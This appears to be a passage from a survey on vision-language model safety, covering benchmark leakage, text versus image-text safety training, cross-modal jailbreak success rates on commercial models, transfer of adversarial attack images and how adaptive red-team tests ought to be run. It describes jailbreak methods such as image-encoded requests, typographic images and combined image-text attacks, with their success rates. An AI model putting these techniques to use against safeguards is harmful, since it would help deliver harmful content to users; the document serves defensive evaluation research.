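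Hu and colleagues measured leakage in four benchmarks, using an image-capable version of Llama Guard as the judge. It rated 65.36% of the image-text pairs in JailbreakV's raw requests unsafe, and 65.00% were unsafe both as pairs and on the text alone. The two figures differed by less than one percentage point in all four benchmarks. A judge that makes little use of images would produce the same pattern, so the exact amount of leakage is uncertain.

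The objection weakens one of the main arguments for text unlearning, because Chakraborty and colleagues relied partly on JailbreakV when they concluded that unlearning on text alone was enough. The objection applies less to typographic images that come with neutral typed text. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* and Xiao and colleagues both class FigStep's typed text as safe, so leakage can't explain why unlearning on text protected three models against FigStep.

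To build a test without leakage, Hu and colleagues followed four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote harmful questions and image descriptions about chosen risks, and Qwen2-VL-72B wrote harmful questions about existing images.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the questions so that they no longer revealed the harm, and the researchers discarded any that were still harmful or had lost their meaning.
3. An image generator made pictures from the descriptions, and Qwen2-VL-72B checked them and asked for new versions where needed.
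4. GPT-4o and then the researchers removed pairs that were mismatched or safe.

VLSBench has 2,241 pairs in six categories. Many of its pictures show something harmful, such as drugs or an illegal weapon, so it mostly tests whether a model detects harm in the picture. SIUO is the better test of the cake problem. Hu and colleagues report that two detectors of unsafe images flagged none of VLSBench's pictures, but these detectors mainly target sexual content, and a broader image guard could catch some of the pictures.

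### Text training on a test without leakage

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on either text-only safety data or VLGuard's image-text data. The table gives the share of safe answers on SafeBench, one of the benchmarks with leakage, and on VLSBench. Answers with an adequate warning count as safe on VLSBench.

| Model | Test | No extra training | Text data | Image-text data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
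| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SafeBench | 50.61% | 96.40% | 99.20% |
| | VLSBench | 6.60% | 13.99% | 21.26% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | SafeBench | 64.60% | 97.80% | 99.00% |
| | VLSBench | 8.65% | 14.71% | 28.03% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | SafeBench | 87.20% | 98.80% | 100.00% |
| | VLSBench | 13.77% | 67.42% | 78.39% |

Image-text data did better than text data on every model on VLSBench, but on SafeBench text data could easily seem just as good. The two datasets also differ in content, so the channel may not explain the whole difference.

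Text training still achieved 83% of the improvement from image-text training on Qwen2-VL-7B, 50% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 31% on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Safety learned from text may carry over better in models that understand images better. Part of the gain could also come from models adding warnings more often, which VLSBench can't detect because it has no harmless pairs.

On a sample of VLSBench, a written safety instruction raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers from 6.6% to 44.5%, more than any of the training methods achieved on that model. Replacing the picture with a caption was less reliable. It raised the safe share from 16.0% to 22.5% on Qwen2-VL-7B but lowered it from 17.0% to 11.5% on InternVL2.5-8B. The paper still recommends captions in general.

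The study also casts doubt on whether text unlearning preserves a model's general abilities. After Hu and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model gave safe answers to 99.80% of SafeBench but scored zero on MME and MM-Vet because it kept repeating itself. Chakraborty and colleagues had found no loss on VQA-v2, so the damage may depend on the training settings.

### Newer tests of combined harm

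Of the 2024 models, GPT-4o answered only 21.43% of VLSBench safely and Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.78%. Later training has raised scores on open models. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a VLM to ask clarifying questions when a request might be risky. On Qwen2.5-VL, this raised the share of safe answers to 80.17%, from 67.43% with an earlier training method. A question such as "Does your guest have any allergies?" suits an honest user, but an attacker can lie in reply.

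Several newer benchmarks include combined harm as one category among others, which helps evaluators find out which kind of request a defence misses:

- *MSTS* (2025) has 400 unsafe image-text prompts in 40 categories of hazard. Its researchers also wrote text-only equivalents and tried them on two VLMs, which misunderstood the image versions more often and also gave more unsafe answers to them.
- HoliSafe covers five combinations of safe and unsafe images and text, including pairs that are unsafe only together.
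- Uni-SafeBench, from *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), separates requests with an unsafe image, unsafe text, both or neither. In the last group, only the combination is harmful.
- For MSSBench, which Ding and colleagues also used, *SafeRI* (2026) averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe chat questions, so a model that always helps or always refuses scores 50%.

### Deployed models

Whether a commercial model refuses a harmful request can still depend on whether the request arrives as text or as an image. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues found that harmful requests encoded in images succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for equivalent requests encoded in text. They tested 159 requests on six models and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked. The last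 column adds results for FigStep's typographic images, tested in the same way.

| Model | Encoded in text | Encoded in images | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 49.1% |

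Only Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a large gap between the channels. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both versions about equally well, and both Qwen models failed on both. In another type of attack, where the model had to infer the request, text succeeded more often than images on all five models that faced both versions. Azulay and colleagues' results fit the claim that the weaker channel depends on the model and the attack, which is narrower than the systematic failure they describe of text safety training to carry over to images.

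Some attacks fail only because the model misunderstands the request. Across all attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 95.2% of the requests encoded in text but only 45.8% of those encoded in images, and it misunderstood another 37.2% of the image versions. If a later model reads such images better without learning to refuse them, more of the attacks will succeed.

The models' activations are consistent with the earlier work on refusal directions. In Qwen3-VL-32B, Azulay and colleagues found the strongest refusal signal for harmful text and a weaker one for harmful images. The signal was much weaker still when text or an image only implied the harmful part. For those requests, the indirectness seems to matter more than the channel.

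As a mitigation, Azulay and colleagues ran a small text guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on the models' answers. It flagged most of the harmful answers to image-encoded requests and rarely flagged refusals. They attribute the misses partly to the guard's small size and partly to errors by their own judges. The result supports checking answers, but the test didn't include ordinary helpful answers, so it didn't measure the false-alarm rate in normal use. The attacks weren't designed to get past the guard either.

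These results show what to look for in a system card, the safety report that a provider publishes with a model. A card that averaged the two encoded versions for Claude Haiku 4.5 would give 25.8%, which matches neither channel's rate. A customer needs a separate ASR for each channel, another for requests that are harmful only when the channels are combined, and a list of the safeguards in place during the test. The rates should also be measured on the exact model on offer, since providers have released newer models since Azulay and colleagues ran their tests.

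### Attacks that move between models

Evidence about whether an attack image made for one model works on another doesn't settle whether a defence carries over from text to images, or vice versa.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open VLMs. They optimised images against either one model or a group of eight. Every image jailbroke the models it was made for, and safety training in the language model didn't slow the attack. But the images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with the ones attacked.

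Schaeffer and colleagues found that image attacks transferred partially, and only among very similar models. One image, made for a VLM trained on LLaVA's standard data, also worked to some extent on three versions that started from the same weights but were trained on additional data. The score for harmful and useful answers on those versions rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original target. Attacking larger groups of closely related models improved the results further. The researchers don't claim that transferable attacks are impossible.

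In their experiments, an attack image made for an early checkpoint of a VLM stopped working on later checkpoints, although the model had only continued its ordinary training. This is a problem for many tests of defences, because a developer who fine-tunes a model for safety and then reuses old attack images could see the same fall in ASR without any gain in safety. To test the defence properly, the developer has to optimise new images against the defended model.

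Later work has made the transfer of attacks between models more of a concern. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) made one attack image using one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested it on other models. The table gives average ASRs.

| Requests and target models | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.57% | 71.05% |
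| AdvBench, five open models | 5.96% | 52.19% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.10% | 58.50% |
| Mixed set, three closed models | 20.00% | 32.26% |

The evidence is strongest for small open models. The closed models tested were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models that their makers have since replaced. The mixed set also left out the most harmful requests. Judging by the percentages, each model probably received about 50 requests, so the rise on Claude 3 Haiku from 6% to 16% is probably from three successes to eight. Larger target models resisted the attacks better. It isn't safe to assume that borrowed attack images fail on closed models, but these results don't show how often they would work on the largest ones.

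An attacker may not need optimised noise. FigStep's typographic images, which require no access to model weights, succeeded 66.54% of the time on the same five open models, almost as often as the new attack on SafeBench.

### What an adaptive test requires

In an adaptive test, testers should know every part of the defence, including hidden instructions, guard models and their thresholds. If the model's weights are public, testers should use them too.

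Tests also have to cover the whole system at once. Suppose a guard misses 10% of a set of attacks and the model behind it answers 10% of the same set. If the failures were independent, 1% of the attacks would get through. But if both fail on the same attacks, 10% get through, and an adaptive attacker will search for those. Multiplying the results of separate tests can therefore make a system look ten times safer than it is.

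Fixed test sets can also overstate safety. The unlearned models, for example, did worse on typographic images in new styles. ProEAT was tested with attacks on the trained model itself, but only using existing methods.

Testers need to vary both channels together because a change that looks harmless in one may matter in combination with the other. The attack by Cui and colleagues combines special wording with an image. On GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, plain SafeBench requests succeeded 46.03% of the time. The special wording succeeded only 7.62% of the time without the image, but 66.03% with it. Someone who tested only the text would have concluded that the wording made the model safer.

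Pairing 100 versions of an image with 100 versions of a text gives 10,000 combinations. Testing each image with one standard text and each text with one standard image covers only about 200 of them. Testers can't try every pair for every request, so they need a search that uses earlier results to choose the next pair.

The report should state the budget for that search: how many attempts each request received, how much computing the attack used and whether the attacker could see the guard's scores. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a single attempt with an image-encoded request succeeded 15.1% of the time and the best of five succeeded 40.9% of the time. If every attempt on every request had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the ASR after $k$ attempts would be

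$$1-(1-p)^k$$

which gives 56% for $p=0.151$ and $k=5$. The real figure is lower, presumably because the model refuses some requests consistently and is unsure about others. The formula therefore can't replace a test at the full budget. Both channels also need the same budget.

Over-refusal should be measured in the same test as attack success rate (ASR), at the same settings. Suppose a guard has an ASR of 2% and blocks 12% of harmless requests at a strict threshold, but has an ASR of 15% and blocks 1% at a loose one. Reporting 2% and 1% together would be misleading, because the guard doesn't achieve both at either threshold. The model checkpoint, system prompt and strength of any steering should also be the same for both measurements.

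For split requests, the best harmless examples are the other pairings of the same parts. A model that helps with everything gets three of the four peanut-cake pairings right, so a score of 75% can mean no protection. Counting a group as correct only when the model gets all four pairings right removes this problem. A model that ignores the picture can't get the whole group right, because the right response for the guest with the allergy depends on whether the picture shows the cake or the fruit salad.
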